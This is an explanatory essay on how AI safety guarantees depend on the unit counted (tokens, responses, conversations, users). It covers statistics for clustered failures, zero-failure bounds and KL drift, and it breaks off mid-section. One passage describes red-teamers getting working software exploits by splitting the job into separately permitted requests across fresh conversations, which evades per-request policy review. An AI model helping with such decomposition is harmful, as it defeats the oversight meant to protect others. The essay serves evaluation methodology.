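# The unit of analysis in AI alignment guarantees

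## What a guarantee says and what it is counted over

A guarantee about an AI system is a claim that the system has a stated property, such as giving safe answers, telling the truth, or having lost a piece of knowledge it picked up in training. Developers usually support such a claim with a rate, which may be counted over words, answers, conversations or people. The thing counted is the unit of analysis. The choice of unit affects the result a good deal, because a system can fail in few of its answers and still fail many of the people who use it.

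Take an invented log. Four people use a chatbot for a week, and a reviewer reads every response and marks the bad ones.

| User | Conversations | Responses | Bad responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 28 | 2, in two different conversations |
| Ben | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Chloe | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Dev | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 50 | 2 |

Two of the 50 responses were bad (4%), two of the ten conversations contained a bad response (20%), and one of the four users received one (25%). All three figures are correct. An engineer comparing two versions of the chatbot would have good reason to look at responses, while someone deciding whether to give it to a fifth person would probably care more about users.

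Published tests sometimes report more than one of these counts. *TAF-MED* (2026), which tests how language models respond to people who say they intend to treat themselves, reports the share of unsafe responses at each of three turns and the share of conversations with at least one unsafe response. Among conversations that began safely, it also reports the share that later had an unsafe response. The number of conversations that began safely varies by model, since models that fail more often at the start have fewer of them, so the paper prints the numerator and denominator beside each estimate.

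### The five parts of a guarantee

A full statement of a guarantee specifies the property, the unit, how strongly the property holds, the population of cases, and the conditions under which the system runs. The phrase "99.9% safe" gives a number but leaves most of these unspecified.

The property is whatever a grader has to look for, and reasonable graders can disagree about whether the same response has it. In an example from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the language model Claude Fable 5.1, the model answered a request about an injection by declining to name a dose and then explaining how to make the injection safer. Anthropic's grading, which the company calls deliberately conservative, flagged many such responses for their procedural detail, even when they discouraged drug use. A developer that considers such advice sound harm reduction would calculate a higher safety rate from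 the same responses.

The unit is hard to define because someone has to decide what it includes. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues, 2024) discusses a search chatbot whose makers want to know how often it stereotypes people. An annotator who sees only the chatbot's output may label it differently from one who also sees the question that prompted it.

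Guarantees come in three strengths. A guarantee for every case is false if even one case fails, so "every response is acceptable" is false of the log above. A guarantee on average allows failures as long as the mean over all cases is good enough. A probabilistic guarantee limits the chance of failure in a randomly drawn case, or in one more output for the same input.

An average does not describe every case, though people easily read it that way. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) examines an experiment in which researchers added irrelevant text to test questions, across 32 pairings of a model with a benchmark (a standard set of test questions). The median shift in a pairing's average score was 0.0068. The median shift per question, ignoring direction, was 0.0678, about ten times as large, because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. The pairings share questions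 and related models, so the paper treats them as one dataset and not as 32 independent confirmations. It also describes an invented set of 100 questions that would meet a guarantee of stability but not one of low risk, because nothing moves but ten of the questions carry an expected loss of 0.80 both before and after the change.

The population is the set of cases the claim is about. Testers often collect cases by red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that such a sample would vastly overestimate how often a failure occurs in typical use. According to *Position* (2025), a paper on measurement in generative AI, if nobody specifies the population, there is no reason to expect the result to hold beyond the data collected.

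Test conditions can affect the result as much as the model does. Anthropic ran its single-prompt tests on Fable 5.1 both through the programming interface, with no system prompt (a developer's standing instructions, placed before the user's words), and on the consumer site, with its system prompt. Responses to harmful requests were harmless 94.67% of the time through the programming interface and 99.53% of the time on the consumer site. The model weights were identical, but the failure rate was about eleven times as high through the programming interface (5.33% compared with 0.47%).

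Four of the five parts closely resemble those in the template that Chouldechova and colleagues proposed for any evaluation, in which one measures an amount of a concept in instances from a population. They include the conditions in the population, for example a search system's outputs in its current US deployment. It seems better to separate the two, because a developer can rewrite a system prompt while the users and their questions stay the same.

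In Anthropic's child-safety tests without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 99.90% of single harmful prompts and behaved appropriately throughout 84% of longer conversations. This gap can't be attributed entirely to counting conversations instead of prompts, because the cases and the property measured also changed. In the longer test, another model plays a user who follows a written persona and set of tactics, and graders apply a separate rubric. On the consumer site the order reversed, with 99.98% for single prompts and 100% for conversations. Anthropic prints the test conditions next to these numbers, including the absence of the real-time probes and later monitoring it adds in production, but a reader who remembers only "99.9%" loses that information.

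### Units of use and units of training

Claims about what a system does when people use it need different kinds of units from claims about what the system learned from its training data.

| Side | Unit | What one unit is |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Token | The word or word fragment that a language model produces at one step |
| Use | Response | One complete output of the model to one input |
| Use | Episode | One whole conversation, or one whole task that an AI agent carries out |
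| Use | User | One person, with all the episodes that person has with the system |
| Use | Deployment | All use of a given system in a given setting over a stated period |
| Training | Token | One word or word fragment in the training text |
| Training | Record | One item of training data, such as a document or a sequence of text |
| Training | Person | All the records that one person wrote or that contain information about that person |
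| Training | Group of records | Records that share something, such as a source or a subject |
| Training | Training run | One execution of the whole training procedure, ending in one finished model |

The units of use mostly nest, with tokens making up responses, responses making up episodes, and so on up to the deployment. The training units overlap much more. A single news article may mention thirty people, and one person's address may appear in thousands of records, so removing a record does not necessarily remove a person from the data. The training run is also a unit because training involves chance. Two runs on the same data can start from different random values and process the records in a different order, which produces somewhat different models. A claim about a training method is therefore a claim over many runs, even though a company normally releases the model from only one.

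Users need a separate row because a person can combine the results of several conversations into something harmful even if each conversation looks acceptable. Trajectory Labs, a firm that tested Fable 5.1 for Anthropic, tried to get the model to reproduce known software exploits. In ten sessions, the testers split the job into requests that Anthropic's policy allows individually, such as explanations of a type of vulnerability. Four of those sessions ended in a working exploit. A weaker model supplied the critical steps in all four, and in one of them Fable 5.1 had written components as separate, harmless-looking tasks in fresh conversations. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results unaided, so the practical harm is debatable. Still, a reviewer who checked each request separately against the policy would have found little to flag.

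Four kinds of work make claims over these units:

- Evaluations are tests that give a system a set of inputs or tasks and score what it does.
- Unlearning methods change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned from certain records, or so that it no longer shows certain knowledge.
- Influence functions estimate how a model's output would change if its developers removed given training data or gave it a different weight.
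- A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a similar shape in its treatment of misaligned models, where eight numbered claims lead to an overall assessment of risk.

### The unit sampled and the unit harmed

Two other units are easy to confuse with the unit of analysis. One is the unit sampled to collect the data. The other is the unit of harm, meaning the person, group or society that suffers it.

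Suppose a hospital lets its nurses look up doses with a chatbot. An auditor draws 200 conversations at random, grades every response in them, and finds that 1% of the responses gave a wrong dose. The auditor sampled conversations and calculated the rate over responses, but the harm falls on patients, who don't use the chatbot themselves. The auditor can't work out from the 1% how many patients were endangered, because one patient may come up in six conversations with three different nurses, and one conversation may cover half a ward.

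Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, called the error of confusing the unit of analysis with the unit sampled pseudoreplication. He imagines a researcher who wants to know whether maple leaves rot at different speeds in one metre and in ten metres of water, and who sinks eight bags of leaves at a single spot at each depth. A significance test on the sixteen bags can show that the two spots differ, but not that the two depths do, because two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much. The sample contains only one location per depth, measured eight times. Hurlbert checked 176 published experiments and found pseudoreplication in 48 of them, which was 27% of the total and 48% of those that used statistical tests.

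Responses in one conversation are not independent, because each depends on what came before. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (Schessl, 2026) measured how this affects research on chatbots by testing whether measurements of a turn were associated with labels for manipulative behaviour, using 11,639 pairs of turns from 202 conversations. When Schessl treated the turns as independent, 65 associations passed the usual screening for significance. When the analysis corrected for the dependence between turns and resampled whole conversations, 30 of the 65 (46.2%) failed the corrected test.

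Part of the correction is a formula for the effective number of observations. If x is the measurement and y the label, and ρx and ρy are the correlations of each with its own value one turn earlier, then

n_eff = n × (1 − ρxρy) / (1 + ρxρy).

In Schessl's worked example, a conversation has 200 turn pairs, with ρx = 0.8 and ρy = 0.33. The product is 0.264, which reduces the effective number of pairs to about 116. The p-value for a correlation of 0.15 between measurement and label then rises from 0.034 to 0.11, so the correlation is no longer significant at the conventional 0.05 level.

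The effect of the mistake depends on the data. On three public collections of dialogue, Schessl found that the naive and corrected tests largely agreed, with failure shares of 0%, 0% and 5.3%. His own collection of 202 conversations comes from only four people, one of whom contributed 79.1% of the turn pairs, so the sample size for generalising to chatbot users is four.

The same issue arises when researchers sample many outputs from one prompt. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), which studies how narrow training can produce broad misbehaviour, treats a prompt, its paraphrases and all the outputs drawn from them as one unit. For one of its measurements, counting each row of data as independent would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold, making the estimate look far more certain without changing its value.

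Training runs are perhaps the closest equivalent in AI to Hurlbert's lake. If a researcher trains one model with each of two methods and asks both models a thousand questions, the results are good evidence of how the two models differ but weak evidence of how the methods differ. However, Hurlbert noted in a later reply to a critic that valid tests exist for some experiments that apply each treatment only once.

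### From group averages to individuals

A different mistake occurs when somebody takes a figure for groups and reads it as a fact about the members. In 1950 the sociologist Robinson, in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, showed how badly this can go wrong with figures from the 1930 US census. Across individual people, being foreign-born and being illiterate had a correlation of +0.118, so immigrants were somewhat more likely to be unable to read. Across the 48 states, the correlation between the percentage of immigrants and the percentage of illiterate people was −0.526. Across the nine large census divisions it was −0.619. A reader of the state figures would have got the sign wrong. (The idea is older than Robinson's paper and the usual name is younger: *Individuals are not small groups, II* (2019), a blog post on the subject, traces the idea to the psychologist E.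 L. Thorndike in 1939 and the term "ecological fallacy" to the sociologist Hanan Selvin in 1958.)

Such a reversal can arise if immigrants settle mainly in states where the native-born read well. Robinson's general explanation is that a state's percentages are computed from totals, and many arrangements of individuals produce the same totals, so the percentages cannot show whether the immigrants are the ones who cannot read.

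The chatbot log's rates per conversation and per user can also change while its totals stay at 50 responses, ten conversations, four users and two bad responses. If both bad responses fall in one of Ana's conversations, the rate per conversation drops from 20% to 10%. If one goes to Ana and the other to Ben, the rate per user rises from 25% to 50%. The rate per response is 4% throughout, and converting it to either of the other rates requires both a formula and some knowledge of how the failures cluster.

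## Converting a failure rate from one unit to another

To turn a rate per response into a rate per conversation, start with a count. If a fraction p of responses are bad and conversations have n responses on average, the average conversation contains np bad responses. Dividing np by the average number of bad responses in those conversations that have any gives the share of conversations with at least one:

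share of conversations that fail = np ÷ (bad responses per failing conversation)

In the chatbot log, p is 4% and n is 5, so np is 0.2. The two bad responses were in different conversations, so the divisor is 1 and 20% of conversations had a bad response. The same calculation works for users, who had 12.5 responses each on average: 12.5 × 4% is 0.5. Ana had both bad responses, so the divisor is 2 and 25% of users had a bad response.

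The identity holds for any log, but someone with only a rate per response doesn't know the divisor. They can still put limits on its value.

### Limits with and without independence

Suppose every conversation has exactly n responses, and a share p of all responses are bad. A failing conversation has between one and n bad responses, so the share of conversations that fail is at least p and at most np (or 1, if np is more than 1). The upper limit is known as the union bound.

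Both limits could occur in practice. Suppose the hospital chatbot has conversations of 50 responses and gets 0.1% of its responses wrong. If the errors come from a faulty drug table that loads in one conversation out of a thousand and makes all 50 responses wrong, 0.1% of conversations fail. If instead the chatbot can err only when answering a question about a dose, and each conversation contains one such question, each error falls in a different conversation and 5% of conversations fail.

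Independent failures give a figure between the two. Independence means that one response going wrong doesn't change the chance that another will. Each response is good with probability 1 − p, all n are good with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one failure is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.1%:

| Responses in the set | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
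| 10 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 4.9% | 5% |
| 200 | 0.1% | 18% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 63% | 100% |

When the expected number of failures per conversation, np, is small, a developer can use the union bound instead of assuming independence, and the required failure rate barely changes. To keep failures below 1% of 50-response conversations, the union bound requires a rate of 0.0200% per response, and the independence formula requires 0.0201%. At 1,000 responses and a failure rate of 0.1% per response, the union bound is 100%, which is uninformative, and the 63% figure depends entirely on assuming independence.

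The lower limit also depends on the conversations being equally long. If nine conversations consist of one good response each and the tenth consists of 91 bad ones, 91% of responses are bad but only 10% of conversations fail. The failure rate per response can therefore be higher or lower than the rate per conversation.

### The same average with a different spread

A language model draws each output with fresh randomness, so Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, treats repeated outputs from one prompt as independent trials with a fixed probability of failure. That seems reasonable for a single prompt under fixed settings. But Broadwater also found that the probability differs a good deal from prompt to prompt. This makes results pooled across prompts dependent, because a prompt that has failed once is more likely than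 the average prompt to fail again.

Three invented systems illustrate how much this matters. Each fails on 1% of first tries. A tester then runs every prompt 100 times.

| System | Prompts that fail at least once | Failures per failing prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Every prompt fails 1% of the time | 63% | 1.6 |
| Most prompts hardly ever fail and a few fail often | 22% | 4.6 |
| 1% of prompts always fail and the rest never do | 1% | 100 |

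A test with one try per prompt would give a failure rate of about 1% for all three systems, because the average prompt fails once in 100 tries in each. The difference in the middle column therefore comes entirely from the divisor on the right.

The middle row uses a model from Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They assume that failure probabilities across prompts follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The average failure probability is α/(α + β), and the share of prompts that fail at least once in n tries is

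1 − Γ(α + β) Γ(β + n) / (Γ(β) Γ(α + β + n)),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that aren't whole. The row takes α = 0.1 and β = 9.9.

When each prompt is tried more than once, variation in failure rates between prompts can only lower the share of prompts that fail at least once. A failed prompt counts once, however often it fails, and when rates vary, more of the failures are repeats on the same prompts. So the formula 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the average failure rate and n is the number of tries per prompt, overestimates this share whenever the rates differ.

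It does give the right figure, though, when somebody draws 100 fresh prompts at random and tries each once. The chance of at least one failure is then 63% in all three systems. In the third system, a person who asks 100 unrelated questions has a 63% chance of seeing a failure, while a person who asks one question 100 times has a 1% chance, even though both make the same number of queries.

Developers can change the spread without noticing, because the average may barely move. In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), varying the temperature, which controls how random a model's outputs are, greatly changed the distribution of attack success rates across prompts. The average success rate of single attacks stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures.

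### Clustering and the effective sample

The same unevenness makes a test less informative than its size suggests. Responses from one conversation tend to be good or bad together, so the fiftieth response adds less information than the first. Statisticians measure the resemblance with the intra-cluster correlation r. If θ is a conversation's own failure rate, then

r = Var(θ) / (p(1 − p)).

This correlation is 0 if all conversations have the same underlying rate and 1 if every conversation is either entirely good or entirely bad. For prompts, it is 0, 0.09 and 1 in the three systems above, so a correlation of only 0.09 was enough to reduce 63% to 22%.

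With m responses per conversation, the effective sample size is the total number of responses divided by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)r, where r is the correlation between responses in the same conversation. For 100 conversations of 50 responses each and r = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5, so the 5,000 responses carry about as much information as 196 independent ones. Longer conversations would add little, because the effective sample size can't exceed the number of conversations divided by r, which is 200 in this example.

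A correlation of 0.5 falls within the ranges measured between repeated runs of the same task. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025), usually using 64 runs per question, found correlations of 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a benchmark of reasoning and tool use, and 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests retrieval across documents. These figures concern correct answers, so they are only a rough guide to how bad responses cluster within a conversation.

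Mustahsan and colleagues also compared two ways of dividing 400 runs among tasks. Running 100 tasks four times each gave a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) 68% lower than running ten tasks 40 times each. Their example implies a correlation of about 0.83, higher than any they measured, but the reduction would still be 65% at a correlation of 0.5. A tester with a fixed number of runs should therefore add tasks before adding repeats, unless the purpose is to measure the spread itself.

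The design effect treats every pair of responses in a conversation as equally similar, while Schessl's correction for turns starts from the correlation between neighbouring turns. The design effect fits better if the failures come from something that lasts for the whole conversation, such as its topic, and Schessl's correction fits better if they come from something that fades after a few turns.

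The most widely cited treatment of this problem for language models is by Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Miller, who works at Anthropic, regards the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger imagined population of questions, and makes five recommendations:

- Report a standard error with each score.
- Where questions come in related groups, calculate a clustered standard error.
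- Reduce noise by sampling several answers per question, or by using the probabilities the model assigns to its next token.
- Compare two models through their differences on each question.
- Calculate in advance whether the test has enough questions to detect the difference of interest.

For the clustered standard error, one takes the ordinary squared standard error and adds a term for resemblance within groups:

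SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here n is the number of questions, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different questions in the same group. If the scores in a group tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. This method does not require estimating r first.

Miller applied it to three tests using Anthropic models. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage of text, and MGSM contains 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The design effect is the square of the ratio of the two errors, and the last column is calculated from it.

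| Test | Questions | Groups | Ordinary error | Clustered error | Ratio | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

The correction is large for DROP but almost negligible for RACE-H, even though both are reading tests, so a tester has to calculate it for each test. For MGSM, whose groups all have ten members, the implied r is about 0.28.

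Sampling several answers to each question also creates groups. Miller warns against treating K answers to each of N questions as KN independent observations. The tester should average the answers to each question and calculate the error from the N averages. In Miller's example, where difficulty is uniformly distributed, going from one answer to two reduces the variance by a third, and no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier answers. On a true-or-false test, that can turn questions the model sometimes gets right into questions it always or never gets right. This removes the noise within questions, but in one example it triples the variance between them.

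These statistical methods are not new. *evalci* (2026), a software library for these calculations, describes all its routines as decades old and says that evaluators lacked a standard tool.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object to using Miller's method on small tests. The method relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve. In their simulations with 100 independent questions, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. Intervals corrected for clustering were also too narrow on small clustered tests. They accept the method for tests with thousands of questions, which is the size of the three tests Miller corrected for clustering.

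This objection is strongest for safety tests, where the goal is zero failures. If a test finds no failures, the formula √(s̄(1 − s̄)/n) gives a standard error of exactly zero, even after only ten responses, which wrongly implies certainty that the system never fails.

### When a test finds no failures

It is better to calculate how high the true failure rate could be before seeing no failures became surprising. If each of n independent trials fails with probability p, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, so after 3,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound is about 0.1%. If the true rate were any higher, 3,000 trials would produce no failures less than 5% of the time.

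This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting operations without complications, and credited the formula to Hanley. They restricted it to samples of more than 30. For smaller samples, the exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is easy to calculate.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied the same reasoning to AI safety tests. If a model fails on none of the 520 harmful prompts in AdvBench, a widely used test set, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would still pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 2,995 prompts without a failure, and bounding the much rarer failures that matter at deployment scale would take far more.

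The bound applies only to the unit the tester sampled. Suppose four people each hold 15 conversations of 50 responses, and the tester finds no failures in the 3,000 responses from these 60 conversations.

| Unit | Number | 95% upper bound | What must be independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | 3,000 | 0.1% | All responses |
| Conversation of 50 responses | 60 | 4.9% | All conversations |
| User with 15 such conversations | 4 | 53% | The four users |

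If failures cluster heavily by user, only the last row can be relied on, and it is too weak to be reassuring. Collecting 3,000 single-response conversations instead would give a bound of 0.1% on the failure rate of first responses, but applying that bound to the fortieth response requires the further assumption that late responses fail no more often than early ones.

Adaptive attacks are especially easy to miscount. An expert may send a hundred prompts, basing each on the model's answer to the one before. Kaur counts this as one trial, because an independent repeat would have to start again with a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over. Counting it as a hundred trials would give a bound of about 3% under the rule of three, when the evidence supports almost no bound.

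Developers' reports don't always contain what the rule needs. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) audits selected zero or near-zero results from several companies. An OpenAI result concerned repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic's denominator was the number of tasks, each tried 30 times. In Google's Gemini report, each challenge got between 5 and 30 tries, depending on its complexity. None of these counts can simply be used as n. A "0%" reported without a denominator and a rounding rule is even less useful, because it may not even mean that there were no failures. The audit examined one document per developer, so it can't show how common such reporting is.

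### What a conversion needs

Exposure is usually the easiest quantity to find, since developers can log how long conversations are. But the average length isn't enough for the conversion. Suppose each response independently has a 1% chance of failing. If every conversation has 50 responses, 39% of conversations contain a failure. If half have one response and half have 99, the average length is still 50, but 32% of conversations contain a failure.

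Published results seldom report dependence. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from AI developers and found it in none of them. One of them, the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, says that the model gave a response more harmful than a reference refusal on four of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and Kaur points out that the card doesn't say how many of those were harmful. If one harmful response was enough to count a prompt, there were between 4 and 20 harmful responses, or 0.24% to 1.2% of the total. The card notes that in one of the four cases about half of the responses were affected, so the failures were at least partly clustered.

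A tester has to try the same cases more than once to learn how much the failure rate varies between them. A statistical model can then separate the difficulty of each case from chance variation, as Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) do for the US standards institute NIST in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. The variation between cases matters most when users or attackers can return to the cases that fail.

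The conversion also depends on whether one failure is enough to cause the harm. One response containing a working recipe for a poison may be enough, but flattery probably takes many responses to erode somebody's judgement. If the harm takes k failures, and a conversation has n responses that each fail with probability p, the probability of harm can be as high as np/k. For example, suppose a conversation has 50 responses, the failure rate is 1%, and the harm takes three failures. If failures are independent, 1.4% of conversations reach three. If failures always come in threes, 17% do, although the share of conversations with any failure falls from 39% to 17%. When failures cluster like this, assuming independence is cautious for the poison recipe but underestimates the harm from flattery by a factor of twelve.

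## Tokens and claims within a response

The same arithmetic applies inside a single response. At each step, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything written so far, and the software draws one token according to those probabilities. The probability of a whole response is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(response) = P(token 1) × P(token 2, given token 1) × … × P(token n, given all earlier tokens)

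If three tokens have probabilities of 50%, 80% and 25%, the three-token response has a probability of 10%, the product of the three. This product becomes extremely small for long responses. A response of 1,000 tokens that each had a probability of 90% has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶, even though every token was by far the most likely choice. Researchers therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

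The standard training loss is the average of −ln P(token) over the training text. A per-token average is practical because every position in a document supplies a next token to learn from, and dividing by length makes long and short documents comparable. Developers often also state per-token limits on how much further training may change a model. But users read whole answers, and they can't infer from a low average loss how many of those answers are good.

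### The argument that long answers must fail

In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used this product to argue that the probability of an entirely correct answer falls toward zero as the answer gets longer. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), which disputes the argument, restates it with numbers. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, an answer of 100 tokens is entirely right with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 1,000 tokens, the probability is about 0.004%. Lowering the error rate only slows the decline, since for any constant error rate e above zero, (1 − e)ⁿ approaches zero as the length n grows.

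The algebra is correct, so the dispute is about the premises. The argument assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every token, that an answer can't recover from an error, and that every token matters equally.

If errors come in bursts, more answers contain none, as with clustered failures in conversations. There is some evidence of bursts, though it isn't all reassuring. A model learns mostly from text that people wrote but generates from its own text, so after a mistake it may face a context unlike anything in its training. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) tested whether the usual per-token measure detects this problem. The measure correlated at 0.9997 with the average error per step, but at only 0.4003 with a measure of accumulated error. An error rate measured on human text may therefore be too low for the model's own output.

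*Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022) found something similar in two small versions of GPT-2. It predicted the error for whole sentences by multiplying the average error in the models' token probabilities by sentence length. This simple compounding underestimated the actual error as sentences got longer. Both results are old, and they concern errors in probabilities more than wrong answers.

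The premise about recovery looks weaker. *Beyond Exponential Decay* points out that models routinely correct themselves mid-answer and that their multi-page outputs hold together. Even a little recovery greatly changes the result. Suppose that at each token, an answer that is on track has a 1% chance of going off track, and one that is off track has a 10% chance of returning. The chance of being off track at the end levels off at about 9% as the answer gets longer.

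*Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) still maintains that a model can't roll back an early error by itself, and that the error may spread through the rest of its reasoning. This is true in the sense that the model can't delete a token, but it can write a correction afterward. The paper's measure of disturbance also differs from error in the ordinary sense. It sums the gaps in log-probability between the token the model rated highest and the token drawn at each step. If a model slightly prefers "large" but draws "big", the gap is positive even though the model has made no mistake.

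Whether a response can meet a guarantee by correcting an earlier error depends on the property guaranteed. A guarantee that the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct can still hold if the working contains a false start, but a guarantee that a response won't contain dangerous instructions is broken even if the response later withdraws them.

As for the equal importance of tokens, *Beyond Exponential Decay* proposes a model with two error rates. An answer of n tokens has k key tokens, which carry the real decisions, and grammar and context nearly determine the rest:

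P(correct) = (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Concentrating errors in key tokens does not by itself make answers more likely to be right. If 10 of 100 tokens each fail 10% of the time and the others never fail, the average error rate is still 1%, and 35% of answers are right, slightly fewer than if the errors were spread evenly. Accuracy falls more slowly with length if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the answer. Suppose key tokens fail 1% of the time, other tokens never fail, and a 100-token answer has 10 key tokens. Then 90% of such answers are right. If a 1,000-token answer has 20 key tokens, 82% are right. If it has 100, so that key tokens grow in proportion to length, only 37% are right, and accuracy again decays exponentially as answers get longer.

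The main question is therefore how k grows with n, which probably depends on the task. A long description of a holiday may contain few decisions that could ruin it, while a long proof may contain one in every line. *Beyond Exponential Decay* infers that there are key tokens largely from the fact that long outputs work better than a uniform error rate would allow. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) analyses token by token how reinforcement learning (training by reward) changes a model, and finds that few of the changes matter. This is evidence about where the model differs before and after training, but only indirect evidence about where either version goes wrong.

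LeCun's argument therefore doesn't establish that long answers must fail, but it does show that a constant error rate per token would have to be tiny to be useful. For 99% of 1,000-token answers to be free of errors, independent errors could occur in only about one token in 100,000. The same reasoning comes up for agents, with steps in place of tokens.

### How small drifts add up

Developers who train a model further often want it to stay close to an earlier version. They usually measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new model P and an old model Q, it is

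KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) ln(P(y) / Q(y)),

where the sum runs over all possible responses y. It is zero if the two models give every response the same probability. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

The divergence over a response equals the sum of the expected divergences at each token. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof. Each model's probability for a response is a product over tokens, so the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities is a sum over tokens. When this sum is averaged over responses from the new model, each term becomes the expected divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities, given what the new model has written so far. When responses vary in length, the decision to stop must also count as a token.

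A drift of 0.01 nats per token sounds negligible, but over 1,000 tokens it comes to 10 nats. To see what this permits, take an event that happens in one response in a million from the old model, such as a response containing a working recipe for a poison. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) states the rule needed here, the data-processing inequality, by which reducing an outcome to a coarser description can't increase the divergence. Reducing each response to whether the event happened gives

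p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ D,

where q is the old probability of the event, p is the new one and D is the divergence over the response. Solving for the largest p, with q at one in a million, gives these ceilings:

| Tokens at 0.01 nats each | Total divergence | Highest possible probability of the event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 nats | 0.0016 |
| 10 | 0.1 nats | 0.012 |
| 100 | 1 nat | 0.095 |
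| 1,000 | 10 nats | 0.76 |

At about 1,380 tokens, the total reaches 13.8 nats, the natural logarithm of a million, and the limit no longer rules out the event happening every time. To keep the ceiling at 0.0016 for a 1,000-token response, the developer would need a limit of 0.00001 nats per token.

These are upper bounds, and a model can reach one only if all its drift goes into making that event more likely. In ordinary training, most of the drift probably affects tone, format and subject matter. The limit on drift doesn't guarantee this, however, so a developer who wants to rely on it has to measure how often the event occurs.

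Average performance has a similar bound. *RL Forgets!* (2026), which studies what models lose when developers train them on new tasks, bounds the change in a model's average score by a constant times √(Hd/2), where H is the response length in tokens and d is the mean divergence per token. For a score between 0 and 1, the constant can be 1. With a mean divergence of 0.01 nats per token, the bound reaches 1 at 200 tokens. Such a score can't change by more than 1, so the bound rules nothing out for longer responses.

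A developer can also get the sum wrong by measuring the drift on the wrong text. As *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) points out, the sum is correct only if the text so far comes from the first of the two models in the formula. Suppose the new model has learned an opening sentence that the old one almost never wrote, and behaves very differently from the old one after it. A developer who compares the two models on the old model's responses will hardly ever see that sentence, and so will report a small drift per token.

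Training with a per-token penalty also fails to account for how each token affects the contexts that come later. According to *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025), a popular approach is to compute a divergence loss at each token and adjust the model to reduce the total. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that a penalty on the whole response penalizes each token for the divergence of everything after it, whereas the per-token version penalizes it only for its own. The per-token version therefore does not discourage a harmless-looking token that leads into a passage where the models differ widely.

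A cap on the drift at every token is stricter than a limit on the average, but the caps also add up over a response. *Sparse but Critical* analyses a mixture of two models that takes the next token from the target model where the two differ by more than a threshold ε, and from the other model elsewhere. The mixture's divergence from the target is at most ε times the expected number of tokens taken from the other model. With a threshold of 0.01 nats and an expected 900 such tokens, the bound is 9 nats.

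### Safety training in the opening tokens

An average per token also does not show where in the response a change occurs. Suppose safety training shifts a model by 2 nats at each of the first five tokens and leaves the other 995 unchanged. The total is 10 nats and the average is 0.01, the same as if the change had been spread evenly over all 1,000 tokens.

Something like this was true of early safety training. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2024) compared base versions of the open models Gemma and Llama-2 with their safety-trained versions and found that the training had mostly changed the first few tokens of a response.

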